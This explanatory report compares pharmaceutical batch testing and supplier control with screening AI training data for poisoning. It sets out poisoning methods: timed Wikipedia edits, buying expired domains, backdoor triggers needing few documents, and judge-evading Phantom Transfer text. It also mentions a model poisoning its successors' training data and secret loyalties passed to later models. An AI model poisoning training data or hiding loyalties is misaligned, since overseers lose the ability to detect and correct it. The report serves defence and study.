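| 500 (5%) | 36% |
| 100 (1%) | 82% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 98% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 99.8% |

If 1% of the containers in a batch are contaminated, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of containing only good ones. To catch such a batch 95% of the time, the laboratory would have to test about 300. FDA's *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* (2004) warns manufacturers about the test, using the example of 0.1% contamination. PIC/S's *Recommendation on Sterility Testing* (2007), written for government inspectors, describes a "low probability of detecting anything less than gross contamination".

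Regulators want contamination rates far lower than the sterility test can measure. For medicines sterilised in their final containers, the usual standard, according to PIC/S, is a chance of no more than one in a million that any given unit is non-sterile. To have a 95% chance of detecting contamination at that rate, a laboratory would have to open about three million containers, or 300 whole batches of 10,000.

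PIC/S still sees some use for the sterility test, because it may identify a bad batch even though it can't show that a batch is good. Since the test misses so much contamination, the FDA says manufacturers must treat any lot that shows growth as non-sterile unless they can show conclusively that the laboratory caused the growth. If the evidence is inconclusive, they should reject the lot.

This rule prevents manufacturers from repeating the test until a batch passes. A batch with 1% contamination that fails once has an 82% chance of passing a second test. A developer would make the same mistake if it found one poisoned document, removed it and tested a fresh sample.

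Laboratories improve their chances of finding contamination by choosing where to sample. For medicines filled under sterile conditions, PIC/S recommends taking containers from the beginning, middle and end of the run, and after any interruption. For medicines sterilised by heat, it recommends taking them from the coolest part of the load. A developer could similarly take extra samples from the days after a vendor changed its staff or a website changed owners, but would still need a random sample of everything else.

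Laboratories also have to show that the test can detect contamination. Under USP's *Sterility Tests*, they add no more than 100 microbes of a known species to the nutrient liquid and check for growth. They repeat this with the medicine present, because an antibiotic could stop microbes from growing and make a contaminated sample look sterile.

A developer could do the equivalent for training data by slipping known bad documents into the sample without telling the inspectors. If the inspectors find 45 out of 50, they probably catch around 90% of documents of that kind. The test covers only the kinds of attack the developer thought to include, so it can't measure how often inspectors would miss a new kind.

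### Controlling production and suppliers

USP's *Sterilization Assurance* points out that demonstrating sterility would require testing, and so destroying, every unit. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on process validation, showing in advance that a process reliably gives the right result.

The FDA describes how to validate the decontamination of an isolator, a sealed cabinet in which machines fill sterile containers. Staff put large numbers of hardy bacterial spores in many parts of the cabinet, run the decontamination and count the survivors. They normally look for a 10,000-fold to million-fold reduction. The test can measure a survival rate of one in a million because staff start with so many spores, whereas a sample of 20 finished containers is too small to measure a rate that low.

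A developer could use the same method by running thousands of planted documents through a copy of its data pipeline. It would learn more about rare failures this way than by inspecting a few thousand real pages, but as with the inspectors' test, the result would apply only to the kinds of document it planted. Graf and colleagues did something similar when they added comments to web pages and measured how many passed the filters.

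Regulators have moved further away from relying on end-product testing alone. The EU's 2025 manufacturing rules for veterinary medicines, published on EUR-Lex, state that a sterility test on the end product has limited ability to detect contamination and that manufacturers should not rely on it alone. The European Medicines Agency also plans to make its validation guidance mandatory for manufacturers of active ingredients. The final version is due in April 2028, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA* (2026).

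### Live virus in the Cutter vaccine

On 12 April 1955, the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of hearing that a large field trial had succeeded. Five companies received licences, including Cutter Laboratories in California. The companies made the vaccine by growing poliovirus and killing it with formaldehyde. Two of Cutter's production pools, enough for about 120,000 doses, still contained live virus.

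By the usual estimates, about 40,000 of the children who received these doses developed a mild form of polio, more than 50 were paralysed and five died. The virus spread to their families and neighbours, paralysing 113 more people and killing five more. The Surgeon General asked Cutter on 27 April to recall its vaccine, 15 days after it was licensed.

The companies relied on Salk's finding that equal periods of formaldehyde treatment killed equal fractions of the remaining virus. A graph of the logarithm of the amount of live virus against time was therefore a straight line. The companies could measure the early part of the line and extend it to a point where almost no live virus should remain.

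Suppose that a one-millilitre dose starts with ten million live virus particles, and that treatment kills 90% of those remaining every 12 hours. After three and a half days, one live particle per dose is left. If that rate holds, three days later there will be only one in a million doses, far too few for any practical test to find. But if one particle in ten million is shielded inside a clump of cell debris, about one live particle per dose will remain however long the treatment lasts. Early measurements would look the same in both cases.

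Clumps of this kind probably protected some of the virus at Cutter, which stored filtered fluid before treatment and so allowed debris to settle. The company had extrapolated the line into a range where it no longer held. Process validation can therefore fail badly if production conditions differ from those used to establish the rule.

The safety tests on Cutter's vaccine also failed. Small samples are usually part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it. If about a third of the doses in the bad pools could infect a child, a random sample of 12 had a more than 99% chance of including one. The tests, which used cell cultures and monkeys, must often have failed to detect live virus in the samples.

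Two warnings didn't stop the release. Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines for the government, had found that some of Cutter's samples paralysed monkeys. She told her superiors, but the government still licensed the vaccine. Cutter had also found live virus in several other lots and thrown them away. Companies had to send the government records only for the lots they wanted to sell, so the officials reviewing them didn't know how often the process was failing.

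The government later required larger samples, an extra filtration step and evidence that a company could make several good lots in a row. A developer should similarly ask its data vendors about the deliveries they discarded, because a vendor whose own checks reject one batch in three probably has a problem that also affects the batches it accepts.

The vaccine's danger became visible about two weeks after the first injections. Giving each lot to a small group and waiting before giving it to everyone else might have limited the harm, though it would have exposed that group. Leaving the vaccine on a shelf for a month would not have revealed the virus. An AI developer can test each lot of training data without endangering anyone by training a trial model on it, although a small model may not show what a large one would learn.

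### An imitation that passed the heparin test

Heparin is a drug that prevents blood clots. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, and by 2008 much of the world's supply came from China. In early January 2008, US health officials learned that children at a hospital in Missouri had suffered sudden allergic-type reactions during kidney dialysis. Investigators traced the reactions to heparin sold by Baxter, a US company, which recalled nine lots on 17 January and later almost all its heparin.

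The heparin contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a cheap joint supplement. This form does not occur in nature, so US officials suspected someone had added it to save money. In early FDA tests, it made up 5% to 20% of the active ingredient in contaminated samples. By April, the agency had reports of 81 deaths among heparin patients with allergic reactions or low blood pressure, though such reports can't establish what caused each death. Contaminated heparin had reached at least 11 countries.

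The standard test measured heparin's intended effect, which is to slow the clotting of blood plasma. Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate also slows clotting, enough for the adulterated heparin to pass. Testing a larger sample would not have helped, because an adulterant that makes up a tenth of a well-mixed powder is in every spoonful.

Phantom Transfer, the attack whose examples looked harmless to every judge, closely parallels this case. Training data quality filters that reward fluent, useful text have the same weakness as the clotting test, because an attacker can write such text.

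On 6 March 2008, the FDA published two methods that could distinguish the substances. Nuclear magnetic resonance identifies molecules by how they respond to a magnetic field and radio waves. Capillary electrophoresis separates them by how fast they move through a thin tube under an electric voltage. USP added new tests to its heparin standard in June 2008 and tightened the standard again in 2009.

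Supplier control had also failed. The FDA had not inspected the Chinese plant that made Baxter's ingredient, because FDA staff had confused it with another plant with a similar name. The plant also bought its raw material from workshops and traders further up the chain, so an audit of the plant alone might not have found the adulteration.

The dates give a rough idea of whether a hold period could have helped. The FDA published the new tests for the adulterant 49 days after Baxter's first recall. If a manufacturer had received contaminated heparin on the day of the recall and held it for 60 days, the lot would still have been in quarantine when the tests were published. A 30-day hold would have ended too early, unless the manufacturer had extended it because of the recall.

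Such a hold works only because someone else used the drug first. If every company had held its heparin for 60 days, the first reactions would probably have come 60 days later, and each company would have had no more warning than before. The same applies to poisoned data that people notice only after a model has trained on it. A hold can still help with a hacked website, even if every developer holds its data, because the site's owner can discover the intrusion whether or not anyone has used the data.

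Regulators tend to add tests for an adulterant after it has hurt people. In January 2025, European regulators revised their advice on sampling glycerol and other ingredients at high risk of contamination with diethylene glycol or ethylene glycol, according to the *General Regulatory Update* (2026) from HPRA, Ireland's medicines regulator. Both contaminants are poisonous industrial chemicals, and dishonest suppliers have sold diethylene glycol as glycerol. Testing for a specific contaminant is like searching for a known trigger phrase in training data. It can be very sensitive, but someone has to discover the threat first.

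### Keeping samples and recalling medicines

Manufacturers keep part of each lot in case a problem appears later. US rules require a reserve sample of every lot of active ingredient and every batch of finished medicine. Each sample must be at least twice the amount needed for the required tests, not counting those for sterility and fever-causing substances. The manufacturer usually keeps it until a year after the medicine's expiry date. When a new test appears, as happened with heparin, the company can run it on samples from lots it released long before.

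Copying data doesn't use it up, so a developer can keep the whole lot rather than a sample and run a new test on every document. Privacy law may prevent the developer from keeping some material, such as conversations that a user wants deleted.

Retained samples are most useful when the company also knows where each lot went. US drug manufacturers must be able to identify which batches contain a given lot of an ingredient and where they sent each lot of finished medicine. With similar records, a developer that found poisoned data in an old crawl could list every model trained on it. The list should also include models trained on those models' output, because the poison might affect them indirectly.

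A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers much faster than a drug company can collect bottles from pharmacies, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for download. In either case, the developer has to repair the model, whereas a drug company can throw away one contaminated batch and sell the next.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug makers can often mix a powder or liquid, check that the batch is uniform, and then learn a good deal about the whole from a small sample. Documents in a training lot don't mix, so a poisoned page leaves no trace in the page next to it. A web crawl is therefore more like a batch of sealed vials, a few of which may contain microbes, than a drum of heparin. Random sampling is the weakest part of batch release for such vials.

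Medicines also have specifications, so a laboratory knows what heparin should contain and how much of each impurity is acceptable. A developer can write a fairly clear specification for some hazardous content, such as a list of dangerous laboratory procedures. But a specification for poisoned data would have to identify which texts could change a future model in ways nobody wants, and there is no known way to identify those texts by reading them.

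A stable process is easier to find in some data streams than in others. A developer can audit a contractor, approve its instructions to workers and check whether the share of bad examples changes from week to week. Model-generated data may be the closest match to factory production, because the developer controls the model, the prompts and the settings. The open web has millions of authors and no production process to validate, so the developer can validate only what its own software does with the pages afterwards.

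A developer could easily adopt named responsibility by appointing someone outside the training team to sign for each lot, with the power to refuse it. The signature would record who had seen the test results and who decided to go ahead, which was hard to establish after Eddy's warning about Cutter. It wouldn't improve the tests, and the signatory would need real protection from pressure to approve a lot when a launch date was near.

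The largest difference is that most rules for medicines deal with accidents, such as microbial contamination, that aren't designed to escape inspection. US regulators added a different kind of protection against deliberate poisoning. In 1982, someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in shops around Chicago and killed seven people. Testing at the factory could not have found the poison, because it was added after the capsules left. The FDA responded by requiring tamper-evident packaging for most medicines sold without a prescription, so that buyers could see whether a package had been opened.

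Checking a frozen lot against its hashes shows whether the data changed during the hold. The check won't detect a web page that was poisoned before the crawler collected it, because the page's hash will still match.

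## What delays have caught in public datasets and software packages

A hold period is meant to catch some of the pages that someone poisoned before the crawler collected them. It works only if somebody discovers the problem while the data is waiting. A frozen dataset doesn't change during the hold, unlike the sample in a sterility test, which takes two weeks because microbes need time to grow. The right length therefore depends on how quickly people outside notice problems. Wikipedia, software packages and a large image dataset provide evidence of how long that takes.

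### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its volunteer editors undo most vandalism quickly. But developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which preserve each article as it was when Wikipedia copied it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could exploit this by editing an article just before it was copied. The snapshot would keep the change even if an editor undid it ten minutes later.

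The attacker has to predict when Wikipedia will copy the article. English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day. If the last snapshot reached an article ten hours after starting, the next one probably would too. Predictions based on the previous snapshot were accurate to within about 30 minutes for most articles.

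Carlini and colleagues then examined edits from January 2021 to June 2022. About 32% of reverted edits had lasted more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In practice, Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would stop an attacker long before they poisoned that many articles.

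One of their proposed defences is a hold, in which Wikipedia would take a snapshot, wait longer than editors usually need to detect vandalism, apply the corrections made in the meantime, and then publish. It would accept corrections only from trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good text. On English Wikipedia, editors made 50% of their reversals within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore cut the share of vandalism left in the snapshot from 50% to 10%.

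These percentages leave out any bad edit that nobody ever reversed. Let *v* be the probability that someone eventually notices a bad edit, and *F*(*T*) the share of noticed edits that editors reverse within time *T*. A hold of length *T* then catches the edit with probability

v × F(T).

For English Wikipedia, *F* is about 0.9 after one day, so a longer hold could catch at most another tenth of the edits that editors ever notice. For crude vandalism, *v* is presumably close to 1. If an attacker wrote carefully enough that editors noticed only one edit in five, a one-day hold would catch 18% of the attacker's edits, and no hold could catch more than 20%.

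Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make changes that affect a model but look valid to a human reviewer, or could choose quiet articles and languages with few moderators, where *F* rises more slowly. Their other proposal, copying articles in random order over 24 hours, would prevent an attacker from timing an edit precisely. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so Carlini and colleagues estimate that the random order would protect about 90% of articles, unless the attacker used extra accounts to keep restoring the edit.

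Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that the foundation adopted either defence. A developer could apply the hold without Wikipedia's help, because Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit. The developer could download a snapshot, wait a few days and remove any edits that trusted editors had since reversed.

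This would protect only a small part of the training data, since Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Most websites have no volunteers watching for bad edits. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted curator who could detect malicious changes, and that a legitimate update can change a page completely. They suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to poison many of them.

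### Web pages that change after indexing

Waiting can also make an attack easier. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names expire after the list is made, and anyone can then buy them and put new images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the list and the people who download from it see different images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images.

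To find out whether people still used old lists, the researchers bought expired domains from ten datasets and recorded the requests they received. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers also searched for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

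Holding a list of web addresses for 90 days would give attackers 90 more days to buy domains on the list, so the hold has to apply to the downloaded images or pages.

Hashes can protect people who have to download images from a list of URLs. The list's maintainer publishes a hash of each image as it first appeared, and the downloader discards any image that no longer matches. The maintainers of six datasets started publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such lists.

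The check stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards a lot of harmless data, because an image's hash changes whenever a website resizes or recompresses it. Carlini and colleagues tried the check on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 copies. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online.

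A mismatch is therefore very weak evidence of an attack. Researchers who compared images by visual similarity found that 183 million in LAION-400M had changed within nine months of release, and they saw nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains. Using a perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes to an image, would discard fewer images, but an attacker can design images to fool it. A developer that keeps its own copy from the start doesn't lose images this way, because the stored files don't change.

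### Cooldowns for software packages

Deliberate waiting is better documented in software. Programmers build on packages of ready-made code, which they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). If an attacker steals a maintainer's login and publishes a malicious version of a popular package, automatic tools can install it on thousands of machines before anyone notices.

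A cooldown is a setting that makes these tools ignore any version younger than a set age. Suppose a package has one version from three weeks ago and another from yesterday. With a seven-day cooldown, the tool installs the older one. If the registry removes the newer version before it is seven days old, the tool never installs it.

Five JavaScript package managers added cooldowns within six months, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates automatically, now waits three days by default. Before that default was introduced, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted Dependabot's cooldown. Of the general delays these projects set, 64% were seven days. Many projects may have copied this number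 from automatic code checkers, whose warnings prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. One such checker treats any delay under seven days as too short.

Most cooldowns allow exceptions. Dependabot lets security updates through at once, because waiting a week for a fix would leave a known weakness open. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes the security company's one-week cooldown, which exempted packages written by its own staff. An AI developer might exempt data written by its own employees, though an attacker who gained access to that source would then face no delay.

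The date a hold counts from also matters. Nesbitt found that for one type of package, Dependabot counts from the day someone wrote the code instead of the day they released it, so a version written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown. A developer holding training data should count from when it froze the lot, because an attacker can put any date on a web page.

### How quickly people found major compromises

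William Woodruff, who popularised cooldowns, examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. In eight of them, the attacker had less than a week between releasing the malicious code and being discovered. He concluded that a seven-day cooldown would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%, as Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports. Major attacks in 2026 came to light even faster:

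| Compromised software | Year | Time from release to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| polyfill.io, a script that websites loaded for older browsers | 2024 | About 4 months |
| xz-utils, a compression tool used in Linux | 2024 | About 5 weeks |
| tj-actions, an add-on for automating work on GitHub | 2025 | About 1 day |
| Nx, a tool for building software | 2025 | About 4 hours |
| Chalk and debug, two small JavaScript packages | 2025 | About 2 hours |
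| Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services | 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| LiteLLM, a package for connecting to AI models | 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| axios, a package for making web requests | 2026 | About 40 minutes |
| TanStack, a family of packages for web applications | 2026 | Under 20 minutes |
| Eight npm packages in the MALFEX campaign | 2023–2026 | Up to about 3 years |

The times for the 2024 and 2025 attacks are rough estimates of how long the attacker had. The times for LiteLLM and Telnyx end at the first report and come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The TanStack time comes from Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026). The axios time comes from the maintainer's account, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list.

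A hold has to last until the warning reaches the person waiting, which takes longer than discovering the problem. Users of axios quickly posted warnings, but the attacker used the stolen account to delete them, and the first malicious version stayed available for almost three hours. PyPI took 72 minutes to quarantine LiteLLM after the first report, by which time people had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Even so, a one-day hold would have been long enough in both cases.

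The table includes only attacks that someone eventually found, so it measures *F* but not *v*. Most of the packages in it also have very many users. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports that attackers had been publishing the eight MALFEX packages since August 2023. In total, those packages had a third as many downloads as the malicious LiteLLM versions had in two and a half hours. Attacks on packages with fewer users probably take longer to discover. Most web pages have few readers, so the time it takes to discover poison on an ordinary page may be closer to that for MALFEX than for axios.

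Some of the discoveries were lucky. The LiteLLM malware had a bug that made it start endless copies of itself and crash the machine, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. A user of a test version of Debian, a Linux system, found the xz-utils backdoor while investigating slow logins, as a commenter on *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* recalls. Debian normally waits 2 to 10 days before moving an update from its "unstable" version to "testing", and the backdoor got through that delay unnoticed.

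A cooldown also does nothing if attackers change something that users have already accepted. In the polyfill.io attack, the attacker bought the domain that websites loaded the script from, much as in split-view poisoning. *Dependency cooldowns* reports that in June 2026, attackers rewrote the version labels of semantic-release-action, a widely used add-on for GitHub. Rewriting an existing label may not create a new release, which leaves the cooldown with nothing to hold. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a harmless script fetched the latest version of another package each time it ran. Reviewers could approve the script before the attacker had published any malicious code.

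Specifying the exact version, preferably by its hash, prevents these substitutions. A reinforcement-learning task that downloads a package while it runs has the same weakness, so a developer would have to freeze the package along with the task.

### If everyone waits

Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that cooldowns depend on other people installing new versions first and getting hacked. If everybody waited, an attack that only its victims could notice would just start later, as with contaminated heparin.

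Woodruff replied that cooldown users mostly rely on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly. These companies can examine a package as soon as someone publishes it. Maintainers may also notice a release they did not make, and some people will always install new versions immediately.

Recent attacks give Woodruff's reply considerable support. A researcher at the security company StepSecurity found the TanStack attack within 20 minutes. PyPI's systems automatically quarantined Telnyx after reports from trusted volunteers. But scanners might not have found the LiteLLM malware, which was discovered because it crashed a machine that had installed it. If everyone waited, cooldowns would still stop the attacks that scanners recognise but would lose much of their value against the rest.

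Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry holds each new version before distributing it. During the wait, scanners and volunteers could examine the version, and the registry could notify the maintainer, so a maintainer whose password was stolen would have time to object. The queue would protect all users without requiring them to change a setting, though the registry would need a way to release urgent fixes early. Notification alone may not be enough, since hackers used stolen access tokens both to submit and to approve malicious LiteLLM packages in October 2026, according to Arghire (2026) in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*.

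Attackers can also adapt to the delay. ActiveState's *Beyond dependency cooldowns* quotes a warning from the monitoring company Datadog that patient attackers may write malware that stays inactive until the cooldown ends. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes malware that unlocks only when certain other packages are present. A scanner that ran one of these packages by itself might miss the malware.

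The free-rider objection is more serious for training data than for software packages. Scanners can look for the suspicious things malicious code usually has to do, such as sending passwords to a stranger's server. A poisoned document does nothing until a developer trains a model on it, and experiments with Phantom Transfer showed that even informed judges can fail to recognise the text. Once a registry such as PyPI removes a malicious version, users who waited can no longer install it by accident, but a developer with a frozen crawl has to find and remove the bad pages itself.

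### Suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a public list of 5.8 billion images and captions that the German non-profit LAION compiled from Common Crawl. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. The paper describing the list appeared in October 2022. In December 2023, 14 months later, researchers at Stanford University reported that the list contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material.

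The Stanford Internet Observatory announced the finding in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The researchers combined hash matching with image analysis and identified 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023.

LAION had filtered the data before publishing it, but the filters missed these links. LAION (2024) reports that it then compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with more hashes from Stanford, so that it could find suspected images without opening them. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008, and released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion images on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. LAION considers 2,236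 an upper limit on the links leading to known material, because many had probably stopped working.

A lot test would almost certainly have missed the problem. Of the 5.8 billion links, 2,236 were suspect, or about one in 2.6 million. A random sample of 10,000 would have had a 0.4% chance of including one, even with a perfect inspector. A 95% chance would have required a sample of about 7.8 million.

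Waiting didn't help either, because hardly anyone was checking the dataset for abuse images. LAION had calculated hashes of its images in early 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues' work on split-view poisoning, so it could have searched for known abuse images about nine months before the Stanford report. It did not compare its hashes with the child protection groups' lists until 2024. Running that comparison before publication could therefore have avoided much of the 14-month delay.

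Rechecking old data is still useful because the lists keep growing. In February 2024, LAION received 1.5 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and found 11 matches. A month later, a fuller set of 2.2 million image hashes and a list of web addresses raised the total to 18. The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, so getting another organisation's list helped far more here than waiting for an update to the first.

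A dataset's publisher can also learn of a problem long after others find it. LAION complains that it heard about the Stanford findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. By then, other people had copied the dataset and trained models on it. LAION could withdraw its own files and urge others to clean their copies, but it could not make them do so.

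### How long a hold would have to be

Judging by discovery time alone, a one-week hold would have caught seven of the ten software attacks in the table. A 30-day hold would have caught no more, and a 90-day hold would have added only xz-utils. The table isn't a random sample, but Wikipedia's record, in which editors made 90% of their reversals within a day, also suggests that a long hold adds little for problems that many people can see.

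Problems surface within hours or days when the affected page or package has many users and the damage is visible, as with vandalism on a busy Wikipedia article or malware in a popular package. A one-week hold would usually be enough to catch these if the developer checks for corrections before releasing the lot.

Other problems, such as the MALFEX packages and the images in LAION-5B, take months to find because few people encounter them or nobody searches for them. A hold of several months might catch some of these, but LAION's experience suggests that a developer would do better to run every available check when the data arrives and again before training.

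Waiting may never expose a poisoned document that looks ordinary and works only with a trigger. People could eventually discover it through another developer's model, but probably not during a hold of a month or two, because developers often release a model several months after crawling the web for it. After the release, someone would still have to come across the trigger and recognise that the model's response was not an ordinary mistake.

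## What developers and governments say about checking training data

Outsiders know little about how AI companies check their training data. Developers describe their filters in a sentence or two. European law mostly requires developers to document their data rather than test it in a particular way. Government agencies offer more detailed advice, but following it is voluntary.

### What developers state

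Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. It says it cleaned the data throughout training with several methods, including deduplication (removing repeated copies) and classification. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also lists deduplication, along with safety filtering and quality filtering. In 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models as open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters). It disclosed at the time that it had reused GPT-4o's filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

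Other open-weight developers have given more detail. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes removing websites with adult content or a lot of personal information, then duplicates, then pages that classifiers scored as low quality. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that labelled more than 30 trillion of the dataset's about 36 trillion tokens for educational value, subject and safety.

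None of these descriptions mentions a hold period, a random sample used to decide whether a lot goes to training, or a check specifically for poisoned data. This is weak evidence about what the companies do, because staff may well read samples of new data without the company saying so publicly, and Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to keep their filters secret. But a developer could still publish its sampling plan while keeping its filters secret.

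Anthropic's risk reports discuss poisoning more directly. In February 2026, the company listed "Poisoning the training data of future models" among the ways one of its own models could cause serious harm. In another report that month, on Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that it expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. That risk could be low because attacks are unlikely or because other safeguards limit what a poisoned model could do, so the rating doesn't imply that the company's data checks would find the poison.

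### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their data came from, how they obtained and cleaned it, and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require developers to hold data before using it or to read a minimum number of documents.

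The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. The code's security measures for the most powerful models include checking training data for signs of tampering, but each company chooses its own method. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act calls for measures against data poisoning "where appropriate".

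China has gone further and set a sampling plan. In 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which companies use for the security assessment they must pass before offering a chatbot to the public. It became the basis of a national standard in 2025. Assessors read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole training set, and at least 96% must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and copyright infringement. Assessors also use keywords and classifiers to check a second sample of at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that sample must pass.

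In acceptance sampling terms, the first plan has a sample of 4,000 and an acceptance number of 160. If the inspector made no mistakes, a dataset with 3% bad items would almost always pass, one with 4% would pass about half the time, and one with 5% would pass about once in 500 attempts. The plan therefore sharply separates moderately bad datasets from slightly worse ones. It works for content that is common and easy to recognise.

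The same plan would not protect against a small amount of poison. If 250 documents in a dataset of a billion were poisoned, the sample would have a 0.1% chance of including any of them. Even if an assessor recognised one, the dataset would still pass, because the plan allows up to 160 bad documents in the sample.

### What agencies recommend

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, a guide for organisations that train or use AI systems. They recommend tracking provenance in a signed, append-only record so that nobody can change data without leaving a trace. They also recommend verifying hashes, limiting access, and asking suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing they know to be compromised.

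The guide also advises anyone who publishes regular snapshots to adopt one of the two defences Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia. Publishers can copy pages in a random order or allow a delay for corrections, which is close to a hold. The agencies acknowledge that the delay depends on reviewers who can recognise a malicious edit.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by the US standards agency NIST, gives security staff a common vocabulary for attacks on AI. It distinguishes between poisoning that makes a model worse in general, poisoning aimed at particular inputs, and backdoors. It also covers defences, including cleaning the training data and inspecting the finished model, and their limits. Neither publication is binding, and neither sets a minimum sample size or a maximum rate of missed poison.

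### Proposals to secure the data as well as inspect it

Banerjee and Aarne argue that inspection alone will not be enough. They give the example of a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, that an attacker can backdoor with 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant 250,000 documents to get 250 through, but that is still only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter removes 99%, 25,000 documents are enough.

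An attacker whose poison design the filter never recognises would not need to plant extra documents. One who relies on volume risks discovery, because the filter would catch almost 250,000 related documents. A developer that read a sample of what its filter discarded could discover the attack, even though some of the poison had already passed.

Banerjee and Aarne pair data auditing with infrastructure security. They recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset, copies in separate locations, and regular hash checks. They also recommend that developers record every filter and transformation they apply, the address and collection time of each web page, and which model generated each synthetic example.

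The last of these records matters because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. This happens only when both models derive from the same base model. Reading a sample would not reveal the trait, but provenance records would at least show which lots could carry it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest scrutinizing data that a model generates for its own further training especially closely.

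*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes tamper-proof tracking of all training data. Forethought is mainly concerned with secret loyalties, where a model covertly advances the interests of a person or organisation. It thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a model with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to its successors.

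Forethought describes three levels of protection. Under Plan C, a company audits the trained model for hidden goals. Plan B adds controls that stop anyone from replacing a widely used model with an altered one. Plan A adds a record of all training data. Forethought suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C, though it calls its paper a rough research note and includes no survey of what they do. It thinks companies will probably reach Plan A before the danger becomes catastrophic, partly because AI will speed up the engineering.

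Under Plan A, a company can filter the data before training, save it all to guide later audits of the model, or do both. The saved data is useful even if inspecting it when it arrives turns up nothing. If auditors later notice that a model favours one politician, they can search its training data for the cause. Drug companies keep reserve samples for the same purpose.

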